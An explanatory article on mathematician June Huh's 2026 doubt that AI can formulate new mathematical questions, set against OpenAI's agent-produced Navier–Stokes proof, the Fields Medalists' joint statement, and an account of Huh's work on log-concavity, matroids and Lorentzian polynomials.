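# June Huh on whether AI can ask new mathematical questions

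## Who is June Huh, and what led to his interviews?

June Huh (허준이, born 1983) is a Korean-American mathematician, a professor at Princeton University and a distinguished professor at the Korea Institute for Advanced Study in Seoul. His work connects combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections, with algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. In September 2026, shortly after signing a public statement on AI with 24 other Fields Medal winners, he told the newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily and the broadcaster SBS that he doubted whether AI can formulate the next big questions in mathematics.

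Huh came to mathematics late. He left high school to write poetry, then studied physics and astronomy at Seoul National University, intending to become a science journalist. Near the end of his degree he took a course from Heisuke Hironaka, a Japanese Fields Medalist whom he hoped to interview, and he stayed on for a master's degree in mathematics. He finished his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2014 and taught at Stanford before moving to Princeton. He won a Fields Medal in 2022. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal every four years to two to four mathematicians under 40, and newspapers often call it the Nobel Prize of mathematics.

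### Problems, proofs and machines

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, and it can turn out to be false. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a computer search and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This counterexample disproved the conjecture, and they reported it in a two-sentence paper.

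Showing that a conjecture is true usually takes more. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement, and other specialists may need months to check every step of a long one. With the programming language Lean, a computer can do much of this checking. Someone writes the statement and the argument as code, and the program accepts the code only if each step follows. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the question they set out to answer.

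The AI systems in this story are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including mathematical arguments. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, running code or looking things up as it goes. Agents can also work in groups and message each other. Developers measure a model's output in tokens, chunks of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

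### What OpenAI's agents proved

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a system of such agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, published the same day, noted that only one of the seven had been solved before.

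The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Nobody knew whether a motion that starts smooth must stay smooth or could develop a singularity, or "blowup", in which the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blowup.

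The Clay Institute's description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force, in unbounded space for A and in a space that repeats periodically for B. Under statements C and D, the motion can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D. In the reported proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Its total energy stays finite, but a vortex spirals inward, stretching as it speeds up, until the velocity becomes infinite.

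The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to find the force that would produce it, but that force will normally blow up too, so the exercise proves nothing. In the new solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove smoothness and others tried to prove breakdown. In some 50 hours, about 100 agents first found a blowup with no outside force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The researchers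 then moved agents over from the other problems, prompted them with the Euler solution, and passed useful findings between groups.

A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, as much text as a million long books. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. OpenAI executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

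The agents built on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were searching for blowups with computer simulations. Starting with his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa instead built them by hand, stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the whole stack has a singularity. By 2023 the pair had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the force, though smooth in each layer, became rough when they combined the layers. The remaining step was to get a smooth force from the same kind of layered construction, and AI systems supplied it. Fefferman told the magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

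Many experts accepted that the result met the prize conditions but were dissatisfied because it depends on a finely tuned force that no natural fluid would experience. On 20 or 21 November, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted an AI-aided proof meant to close that loophole. Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, reported that the two had held back the Lean certificate because they were in a hurry and would release it soon.

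### Who deserved the credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had reason to hurry because they had already lost a race in September. They had worked for about a year, privately and outside their employers' control, to extend the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa method to smooth forces. They used several companies' language models, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They planned to spend some weeks turning the machine-written argument into a readable paper, but word got out, and they published what they had just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours after they published.

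OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted its effort, and it recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with a force. The dispute is over whether their unpublished work also helped the model. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. He knew of almost nobody else using a smooth force to attack the Clay problem, and he did not think a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone. He also wrote that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

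OpenAI denies it, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that the proofs differ significantly. If, as it says, it handed out all four versions of the problem, that would also explain how some agents came to work with a force. But the company "cannot rule out", though it thinks it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. So it denies looking up the pair's drafts but leaves a small possibility that its models were trained on them, and nothing either side has published rules that out. Axios concluded that researchers now have to ask whether it is safe to work on unpublished ideas with the tools of a company that may be competing with them.

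### The medalists' statement

On Friday 11 September, three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao (2026), a UCLA mathematician and 2006 medalist, posted the full text on his blog. He explained that it had grown out of a week of discussion among the signers, who did not consult more widely because they thought the matter urgent.

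The medalists argue that famous problems used to serve as "landmarks and lighthouses". When somebody solved one, the solution almost always contained a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medalists conclude that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, conceptual understanding and insight. (A proxy is something measurable that people reward in place of what they actually want.) They fear that machines could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas by producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster without this slow work of discussion and simplification. Huh took up this argument in his interviews.

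They write that using mathematical problems as a benchmark is "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to ...", and that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They object to companies rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up, without isolating the new methods and without citing the earlier work behind them, which they see as a problem of attribution and plagiarism. They also worry that an idea that an AI system conceives will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop it and pass it on.

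In a passage especially close to Huh's theme, the medalists observe that in many fields, years of training produced not only a final answer but also understanding and "the ability to formulate new questions and ideas". A machine that delivers the answer directly provides it without the understanding and ability that used to develop alongside it.

The demands are vague for such a severe text. The medalists ask mathematicians, AI companies and society at large to address the issues urgently, but they propose no moratorium, no rules for publication and no limits on what companies may attempt. They grant that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study, but think this depends largely on decisions by the people who control the technology.

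| Fields Medal | Signers |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Pierre Deligne |
| 1986 | Simon Donaldson |
| 1990 | Shigefumi Mori |
| 1994 | Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov |
| 1998 | Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen |
| 2006 | Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner |
| 2010 | Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani |
| 2014 | Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer |
| 2018 | Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze |
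| 2022 | Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska |
| 2026 | Yu Deng |

All four winners from Huh's year signed. Tao's name drew the most attention because he had long been the best-known optimist about AI in mathematics. Howlett recalls in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier. Tao did not disown that work, but he now wrote that the situation had "deteriorated markedly".

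Other mathematicians added over 7,400 endorsements within days, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The Leiden Declaration, a more measured document on the same subject from June, had gathered fewer in three months. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed. He added that many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces, as they already do with some human proofs.

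South Korean coverage of the statement focused on Huh. 서 (2026), in *AI가 100년 난제 풀자…허준이 등 필즈상 25명 '집단 경고'*, put his name in the headline rather than Tao's or anyone else's, and identified him in a photo caption as the first Korean to win the Fields Medal. Korean mathematicians also discussed the substance of the statement. Sang-il Oum of the Institute for Basic Science told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that it was very timely, because some companies care only that a language model has solved an open problem and neglect understanding the solution. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, worried about beginners. He said that they learn by getting stuck on exercises, and that a model that immediately gives them one answer takes away the chance to see a problem from several sides. Korea JoongAng Daily and SBS interviewed Huh that same month.

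## What did Huh say, and what did he leave open?

Huh gave interviews to Korea JoongAng Daily, which publishes in English, and SBS, which broadcasts in Korean. This account relies on a short summary that paraphrases both interviews together and does not separate what he told each outlet.

According to the summary, Huh doubts that AI can formulate the next big questions in mathematics. He also warns that if people value only answers to existing questions, mathematics could become like a game, and he fears that this would weaken curiosity and insight. The warning and the fear concern what people value, so both could come true even if AI learned to ask excellent questions, as long as the profession rewarded only answers.

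### The doubt about AI's questions

Huh doubts that AI can ask new mathematical questions, but he does not claim that it never will. Nor does he express doubt that AI can prove hard theorems. He spoke after OpenAI's announcement, and the statement he had just signed refers, as 정 notes, to language models' recent improvement in mathematics. He could accept everything OpenAI reported about Navier–Stokes and still hold his view, because the Clay Institute had published that question 26 years earlier and people had told the agents to work on it.

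The summary does not make clear whether "can" refers to the systems of 2026 or to AI in general. If Huh meant current systems, a new model could prove him wrong within months. A claim about all AI would need a reason why no amount of training or computing power could produce a good question, and the summary gives none. The cautious reading is that he meant the AI he knew and did not rule out that better systems could ask such questions.

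Much also depends on what "big" means. A program can produce endless new and precise mathematical questions, but hardly anyone would care about most of them. Mathematicians usually call a question big because of what people discovered while working on it, which can take decades to become clear. If an AI system had already posed one of the next big questions, people might not know it yet. This makes Huh's doubt hard to refute or confirm quickly.

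It is also unclear whether he meant AI working alone. Suppose a mathematician reads a machine's proof, notices something odd in it and turns that into a research programme. The proof helped, but the person formulated the question. This case is consistent with Huh's doubt if he meant AI without people. He was making a much stronger claim if he meant that AI would contribute nothing to the next big questions.

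Hyunwoo Kwon, the doctoral student at Brown, told 정 about a different worry, that researchers will talk to machines more than to each other and follow only the directions a language model suggests. That could happen even if Huh is right. Researchers might pursue mediocre questions from a model because such questions are quick to get and always available.

### The warning about a game

Huh warns that mathematics could become like a game if people value only answers to existing questions, but he does not say that this has already happened. The comparison makes most sense if he meant a contest with fixed rules, in which the players try to win without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. It is unclear from the summary whose values worry him. AI companies choose which results to announce, but universities, journals, prize committees and newspapers also decide what to reward.

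Sang-il Oum of the Institute for Basic Science gave 정 an example of work that might fit the warning. Some researchers use language models to try many problems at once and report the few they solved. Oum fears that this will cut off the young shoots of mathematics and leave a wasteland. He contrasted it with the habits he grew up with, in which mathematicians do not hurry even after writing a paper, but keep thinking about the result, develop it further, and give talks so that others can build on it. He also sees more and more papers by people without mathematical training who used a model to find a counterexample to some small problem and do not understand what they have written.

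Translation could change how readers understand the warning. English-speaking mathematicians use "open question" and "open problem" almost interchangeably, but Korean has separate common words for a question someone asks, 질문 (*jilmun*), and a problem someone has to solve, 문제 (*munje*). Korean reports on Navier–Stokes use *munje* or 난제 (*nanje*), a hard problem. If Huh used *jilmun* for what AI may be unable to produce, his Korean audience would have heard a sharper contrast between asking and solving than the English suggests. In English, "game" can also mean free play, which many mathematicians would consider a compliment, while the Korean loanword 게임 (*geim*) more readily suggests video games and competition.

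Two Korean articles translated the medalists' phrase "tool and proxy" differently. 홍 (2026), in *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, translated "proxy" with a phrase that means "stand-in". A day later, on the same news site, 정 translated the pair as "a tool and a means". The difference matters for Huh's warning because more of a means normally brings people closer to their goal, while people can accumulate more of a proxy without getting any closer.

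The statement's title caused similar trouble. 서 translated "misalignment" as a mismatch of goals, while 정 used a term meaning a failure of alignment, which is how AI researchers describe a system that does not do what people intended. The first translation is closer to the medalists' complaint, which is about the aims of companies and mathematicians. It also fits Huh's warning better, because the warning applies even if AI systems do what people intend.

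### The fear for curiosity and insight

Huh says that valuing only answers could lead to a loss of curiosity and insight. As summarized, he does not say that using AI is harmful in itself. Kwon, by contrast, worries about what happens when beginners use it. On Huh's account, even someone who never used a language model could lose interest in asking questions if nobody rewarded it.

Huh does not specify whose curiosity is at risk. Established mathematicians have already learned to find their own questions and might keep doing so without much encouragement, but students may never acquire the habit. The public could also lose interest in a subject it knows only through announcements of solved problems. Each of these possibilities would need different evidence, and Huh was making a prediction, not reporting a measured decline.

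### How far he goes beyond the joint statement

Huh's warning and fear follow the medalists' statement closely, but his doubt does not. The medalists fear that people will lose the ability to formulate new questions, and they allow that an AI system may conceive an idea. Huh is more sceptical about the machines themselves. The two views are compatible, since an AI system could have a clever idea for a proof and never pose a question that changes the field.

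Huh's reported points include nothing about plagiarism, credit or companies that rush out announcements, which take up much of the medalists' statement. His points also concern only mathematics, while the medalists, as 홍 reports, see a threat to intellectual activity in general. The medalists also stress that understanding takes time and depends on people talking to each other. The summary of Huh's interviews doesn't include that theme, but four years earlier, in July 2022, Kan reported in *Fields Medal winner highlights importance of communication* that Huh counted communication and collaboration among the attractions of mathematics.

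### What he said in 2022

Huh won the Fields Medal on 5 July 2022, almost five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His remarks that month are therefore not evidence of his views on language models, but they show what he valued in research before anyone was asking him about such models.

When Huh landed at Incheon airport on 8 July, he advised children who hoped to become mathematicians not to be obsessed and to study what they found interesting. "You have to know when to give up," he told reporters, according to Kim's *Obsession NO!, Giving Up OK!... Follow Your Heart and Study Enjoyably*. Kim's *'Nobel Prize of Mathematics' Professor Heo Jun-yi* reports that five days later, at a press conference at the Korea Institute for Advanced Study, he encouraged students to study broadly and to enjoy learning independently.

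This is unusual advice from someone who had just won a prize for solving famous problems. A person who follows it will abandon some questions for others, and choosing what to work on is part of the research. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked on targets that people had chosen. Huh's later warning fits his earlier advice, since curiosity can guide the choice of a question only while that choice is still open. But he was encouraging young people, not setting out a theory of mathematical discovery, and he did not address whether a machine could also learn to choose.

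But much of Huh's own reputation rests on answering questions that other people had asked. Seoul National University's *Mathematics, immersion in borderless freedom* attributes his medal first to solving major problems in combinatorics and then to broadening algebraic geometry. At the July press conference, Huh said that his results made possible many calculations that nobody could do before. Finzi and McCambridge (2026), in *An interview with Professor June Huh*, introduce him as someone who helped to prove the Dowling–Wilson conjecture, which other mathematicians had posed, and to create the theory of Lorentzian polynomials.

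## What is a new mathematical question, and how did Huh's own work produce some?

Thomas Dowling and Richard Wilson posed their conjecture in 1974, and Huh joined the effort to prove it about forty years later. The theory of Lorentzian polynomials began instead with a definition, which Huh and the mathematician Petter Brändén wrote down before they and others started asking what followed from it. Anyone testing Huh's doubt about AI has to decide which of these activities counts as asking a question.

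### Four kinds of question

Posing a yes-or-no problem doesn't require an opinion about the answer. For example, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, a number close to 0.5772, turns up when people add 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. One can ask whether it equals a fraction of two whole numbers without having any idea whether it does.

A mathematician who makes a conjecture commits to an answer. In 1852 Francis Guthrie proposed that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976.

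A new definition can open a subject by giving mathematicians new objects to ask about. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer was working on Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He introduced "ideal numbers" so that numbers in certain larger number systems would split into primes in only one way, as positive whole numbers do. Generations of number theorists then studied ideal numbers for their own sake.

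A programme is a group of linked conjectures, usually with a larger goal. Alexander Grothendieck's "standard conjectures", for example, are about shapes defined by polynomial equations. He hoped they would lead to a proof of the Weil conjectures, which are about counting the solutions of such equations.

Lean can check the answer to a yes-or-no problem or a conjecture, but nobody can prove a definition. Mathematicians find out whether a definition is good by working with it, sometimes for decades. A programme can succeed even if some of its conjectures turn out false.

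### What makes a question good

In *Mathematical Problems*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1900, David Hilbert tried to describe a good problem. It should be easy to understand, because complicated problems put people off. It should be hard enough to tempt mathematicians, but not so hard that they make no progress. Hilbert also wanted it to point towards truths that nobody had found yet.

But he thought it often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, since that depends on what science gains from it. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which looked narrow and unimportant but led Kummer to ideal numbers.

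Hilbert also said that the oldest problems arose from experience, such as counting and measuring. He said mathematicians later produced new ones by combining, generalizing and specializing what they already had, and that each solved problem led to many others. He thought it was mostly futile to look for methods without a definite problem in mind.

About a hundred years later, Timothy Gowers, the medalist who explained in September 2026 why he would not sign the joint statement, distinguished two kinds of mathematician, problem-solvers and theory-builders, by their priorities in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. Theory-builders tend to think that people solve problems to understand mathematics better, while problem-solvers tend to think that people try to understand mathematics to solve more problems. Gowers added that most mathematicians see truth in both views, but few agree with them equally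 strongly.

Gowers's example of a theory-builder was Michael Atiyah, who said in 1984 that he had practically never started out with an idea of what he was going to do. Atiyah talked to people and followed up whatever made him curious, and from this, he said, "interesting questions simply emerge". Paul Erdős, by contrast, left an enormous number of problems but built less theory. Gowers complained that theory-builders treated his field, combinatorics, as peripheral and as a collection of unrelated puzzles.

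Gowers defended the puzzles with an argument that matters for Huh's doubt. He said that mathematicians in a field often meet the same difficulty repeatedly without being able to state it as a precise conjecture, so they pick a particular problem that contains it. One such problem is how large a group must be to guarantee that it includes k people who all know each other or k people who are all strangers. A group of 4ᵏ is always enough, and Gowers spent many months trying without success to replace the 4 with a smaller number. He cared little about the number itself, but he thought any improvement was almost certain to introduce a major new technique.

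Some mathematicians reject the division between problem solvers and theory builders. The book *Mathematics without Apologies* argues that curiosity about problems guides the growth of theories, in a passage that John D. Cook quotes in *Problem solvers and theory builders*. Grothendieck and Robert Langlands were among the most ambitious theory builders, but everything they built addressed specific problems with ancient roots. Huh's career fits this account because his theories grew out of a problem about colouring dots.

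### Colouring a square

In combinatorics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, connecting some of them. If each vertex gets one of q colours, and vertices connected by an edge must have different colours, the number of ways to colour the graph is a polynomial in q, called the chromatic polynomial. George Birkhoff introduced it in 1912, hoping to prove Guthrie's four-colour conjecture.

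Take four vertices in a ring, like the corners of a square. Remove one edge, and the ring becomes a path. The first vertex of the path can have any of the q colours and each later vertex any colour except that of the one before, so the path has q(q − 1)³ colourings. Some of these give both ends the same colour, which the missing edge would forbid. To count them, merge the two ends into a single vertex. The result is a triangle, which has q(q − 1)(q − 2) colourings. Subtracting these gives the answer for the square:

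q(q − 1)³ − q(q − 1)(q − 2) = q⁴ − 4q³ + 6q² − 3q.

With two colours this comes to 16 − 32 + 24 − 6 = 2, which is right, because the colours must alternate and there are two ways to start.

Without their signs, the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 3. They rise and then fall, a property called unimodality. They also have a stronger property, log-concavity, which means that the square of each inner number is at least the product of its two neighbours. Here 4² = 16 is at least 1 × 6 = 6, and 6² = 36 is at least 4 × 3 = 12. Dividing each number by the one before gives 4, 1.5 and 0.5. In a log-concave sequence of positive numbers, these ratios never increase, so once the numbers start to fall they cannot rise again.

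The same subtraction works for every graph and always leads to smaller graphs. It is tempting to check the pattern for small graphs and let the rule carry it upwards, but this doesn't work. Written out, the two polynomials are

path: q⁴ − 3q³ + 3q² − q

triangle: q³ − 3q² + 2q.

The coefficients alternate in sign, and the triangle's polynomial starts one power lower, so subtracting it adds the sizes of the coefficients: 1, 3 + 1, 3 + 3, 1 + 2. Read (1968) showed in *An Introduction to Chromatic Polynomials* that this happens for every graph. But the sum of two log-concave sequences may not be log-concave. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 4, 2, 1 are both log-concave, but their sum is 5, 4, 5, which dips in the middle. To make the argument work, someone would have to show that the two sequences in the rule always have a log-concave sum, which doesn't follow from the rule itself.

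An older method, due to Isaac Newton, also fails. He found that a polynomial's coefficients follow the pattern whenever all its roots are real, but the square's polynomial factors as q(q − 1)(q² − 3q + 3), and the last factor has no real roots. *Unimodal sequences* (Murty, 2024) starts from Newton's result and ends with Huh's.

### From a pattern to a conjecture

Ronald Read ended his 1968 survey of chromatic polynomials with a list of unsolved problems. He remarked that anyone who calculates a few of these polynomials will notice that the coefficients grow and then shrink. He had never found a coefficient with larger ones on both sides, so he thought it natural to conjecture that this pattern always holds. A few years later, Stuart Hoggar conjectured that the coefficients are also log-concave. Both conjectures generalized a pattern in worked examples, which a computer program could also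 do.

Read put the question of what makes a polynomial chromatic, meaning that it belongs to some graph, "first and foremost", ahead of his own conjecture. William Tutte, another graph theorist, joked that the chromatic polynomial had failed to settle the four-colour problem and had instead produced Read's conjecture "for our further bafflement".

Mathematicians remained baffled for about forty years. In *Broken-Cycle-Free Subgraphs and the Log-Concavity Conjecture for Chromatic Polynomials*, Lundow and Markström (2006) tested Hoggar's conjecture on every graph with up to 11 vertices. They needed to check only graphs that stay in one piece when any single vertex is removed, but there are 900,969,091 of those with 11 vertices alone. Their 48 workstations ran for eight months each and found no exception. This was good evidence that the conjecture was true but gave no hint of why. As far as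 they knew, there had been "basically no progress" on a proof.

### Huh's proof

Huh found a proof in 2009, when he was a graduate student. *Milnor numbers of projective hypersurfaces and the chromatic polynomial of graphs* (Huh, 2010) gives another description of the same numbers in terms of algebraic geometry, where log-concavity was already a theorem. The proof does not use the subtraction rule. The paper appeared in a journal in 2012.

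In the square, for example, the four vertices get complex numbers z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ instead of colours. Neighbours must differ, so each edge rules out the points where its two numbers are equal, such as z₁ = z₂. Shifting or rescaling all four numbers together does not change which of them are equal. Ignoring such changes leaves a plane, in which the four edges rule out four lines. Every two of these lines cross and no three meet at one point, so there are six crossings.

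Removing the lines from the plane leaves a space that topologists describe by counting its holes in each dimension. For d lines like these, Huh's formulas give the counts 1, d − 1, and (d − 1)² minus the number of crossings. For four lines, the counts are 1, 3 and 9 − 6 = 3. These are also the coefficients, without signs, of q² − 3q + 3, the factor left after dividing the square's polynomial by q(q − 1).

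A similar match holds for every graph. The ruled-out points are the solutions of a single polynomial equation, and Huh used the map that sends each point of the space to the list of that polynomial's partial derivatives. The same numbers are the degrees of this map, which measure how it wraps one space around another. A theorem going back to Bernard Teissier and Askold Khovanskii guarantees that such degrees are log-concave. Multiplying again by q − 1 preserves log-concavity and turns 1, 3, 3 into 1, 4, 6, 3.

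This settled Read's conjecture. Hoggar had conjectured the slightly stronger statement that the square of each inner coefficient is strictly greater than the product of the two coefficients next to it. Huh (2012) proved this for graphs too, in *h-vectors of matroids and logarithmic concavity*.

Huh credited Gian-Carlo Rota, a combinatorialist who had died in 1999, with two ideas behind the approach. One was to interpret numbers like these topologically, and the other was to look for the source of log-concavity in the geometry of volumes. The connection still surprised people in the field. Kalai (2022), in *The Work of June Huh*, the address that accompanied the Fields Medal, called it "a complete surprise" that nevertheless tied in with developments since the mid-1970s.

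### Matroids

By the time Huh answered the question about graphs, a more general version about matroids was almost forty years old. Hassler Whitney introduced matroids in the 1930s after he noticed that graphs and collections of vectors follow the same rules.

A matroid is a finite set with a list of its "independent" subsets. Every subset of an independent set must be independent. In addition, within any given subset of the whole set, all independent sets that cannot take another element from that subset and stay independent must have the same size.

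For a graph, the elements are the edges, and a set of edges is independent if it contains no closed loop. In the square, any three edges are independent but all four together are not. For vectors, a set is independent if no vector in it is a combination of the others. Four vectors that add up to zero, and have no other relation among them, have the same pattern of independent sets as the edges of the square, so they give the same matroid.

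Mathematicians call a matroid realizable if it comes from vectors over some number system. Every graph gives a realizable matroid, but some matroids don't come from any vectors. One famous example is based on an ancient theorem of Pappus. If you choose three points on each of two lines and connect them crosswise in a certain way, the three new crossing points always lie on a line. The non-Pappus matroid has all the other lines of that drawing but not that last one. It satisfies both rules, but nobody can draw it with straight lines or build it from vectors.

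Each matroid has a characteristic polynomial, the counterpart of a graph's chromatic polynomial. Around 1970, Andrew Heron, Gian-Carlo Rota and Dominic Welsh extended Read's conjecture to matroids. The final form, now called the Heron–Rota–Welsh conjecture, predicts that the coefficients of every matroid's characteristic polynomial are log-concave. Welsh and John Mason predicted that the numbers of independent sets of each size are also log-concave. For example, take the seven nonzero vectors of length three whose entries are 0 or 1, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. They have 1 independent set of size zero, 7 of size one, 21 of size two and 28 of size three. These numbers are log-concave because 7² = 49 is at least 1 × 21 = 21, and 21² = 441 is at least 7 × 28 = 196.

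Huh's first proof covered matroids that come from vectors over the complex numbers and similar number systems. In 2010 he and Eric Katz extended it to vectors over any field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Neither proof covered the non-Pappus matroid, which doesn't come from vectors over any field, so there are no lines to remove from a space and no holes to count.

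### Geometry where there is no shape

To get further, Huh and his colleagues had to find out what the geometry had contributed to the proof. Part of its contribution was an inequality. The ordinary dot product of two arrows a and b satisfies (a·b)² ≤ (a·a)(b·b). If the product instead counts one direction as positive and all the others as negative, as in (t, x)·(s, y) = ts − xy, the inequality reverses, so that (a·b)² ≥ (a·a)(b·b) whenever a·a is positive. With a = (2, 1) and b = (2, −1), for example, a·a, a·b and b·b form the log-concave sequence 3, 5, 3.

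Smooth shapes in algebraic geometry come with a product of this kind. Geometers attach to each shape a ring, a system with addition and multiplication, where multiplication describes how smaller shapes inside the big one intersect. The Hodge–Riemann relations, part of a theory that the British geometer W. V. D. Hodge began in the 1930s, specify which directions in the ring are positive and which are negative. The log-concavity then follows from the reversed inequality.

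In 2004 Eva Maria Feichtner and Sergey Yuzvinsky had defined such a ring for every matroid, realizable or not. The ring belonged to an actual shape if the matroid came from vectors, but otherwise it was only a set of symbols with rules for calculating. Huh and his colleagues could now ask whether the Hodge–Riemann relations still hold when there is no shape, a question that was not in the older conjectures.

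In *Hodge Theory for Combinatorial Geometries* (2015), Adiprasito, Huh and Katz recalled that at first it was unclear how even to formulate the relations for an arbitrary matroid. They also saw "no reason to expect a working Hodge theory" beyond realizable matroids. But an earlier paper had used a completely different method to prove log-concavity for one class of non-realizable matroids, which hinted that the cause of the pattern did not depend on vectors.

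The answer was yes. Peter McMullen had proved similar relations for polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, by changing one polytope into another through small moves and checking that the relations still held after each move. Adiprasito and colleagues found moves that work for matroids. They also showed that the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial, after division by q − 1, come from multiplying copies of two elements of the ring. The reversed inequality then proves the Heron–Rota–Welsh conjecture for every matroid, and the conjecture about independent sets follows. Kalai described this work as extending theorems to "algebraic varieties that do not exist".

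The proof led them to a still broader question. In *Hodge Theory of Matroids*, a shorter account for other mathematicians, Adiprasito, Huh and Katz wrote that they believed a structure of this kind lies behind any log-concave sequence that appears in nature. They listed several very different objects, including matroids and polytopes, for which the same group of relations holds or should hold. The known proofs resembled each other, but nobody could deduce one from another. The only case still unproved was the one in Grothendieck's standard conjectures. Their belief cannot be proved or disproved as stated, because "appears in nature" has no exact meaning. It resembles a research programme more than a conjecture, and researchers can use it to decide where to look.

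The Dowling–Wilson conjecture took a similar path. Its simplest case is an old theorem that n points, not all on one line, determine at least n different lines. Dowling and Wilson predicted comparable inequalities for higher dimensions and for all matroids. Huh and Botong Wang proved them for realizable matroids in 2017, using actual geometric shapes. In 2020 a group of five that included both men extended the result beyond realizable matroids, again by using geometric methods without an underlying shape.

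### Lorentzian polynomials

Brändén and Huh (2019), in *Lorentzian polynomials*, used the sign pattern of the reversed inequality to define a class of polynomials. They considered polynomials in several variables whose terms all have the same total degree. In degree two, such a polynomial is strictly Lorentzian if all its coefficients are positive and its matrix of second derivatives has one positive eigenvalue and the rest negative. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. This sign pattern also describes space and time in relativity, and physicists name it after Hendrik Lorentz.

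For degree d above two, a polynomial with positive coefficients is strictly Lorentzian if each of its partial derivatives is. Differentiating d − 2 times therefore reduces every case to degree two. Brändén and Huh also included the limits of such polynomials, which allows some coefficients to be zero.

One of their examples has two variables, which they call w₁ and w₂:

2w₁³ + 12w₁²w₂ + 18w₁w₂² + θw₂³.

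This is Lorentzian exactly when θ lies between 0 and 9. Dividing the coefficients by 1, 3, 3 and 1, the numbers in the expansion of (x + y)³, gives 2, 4, 6 and θ. Log-concavity requires 36 to be at least 4θ, so θ can be at most 9. With two variables, then, the definition amounts to a strong form of the pattern in the square's coefficients, but it also makes sense for any number of variables.

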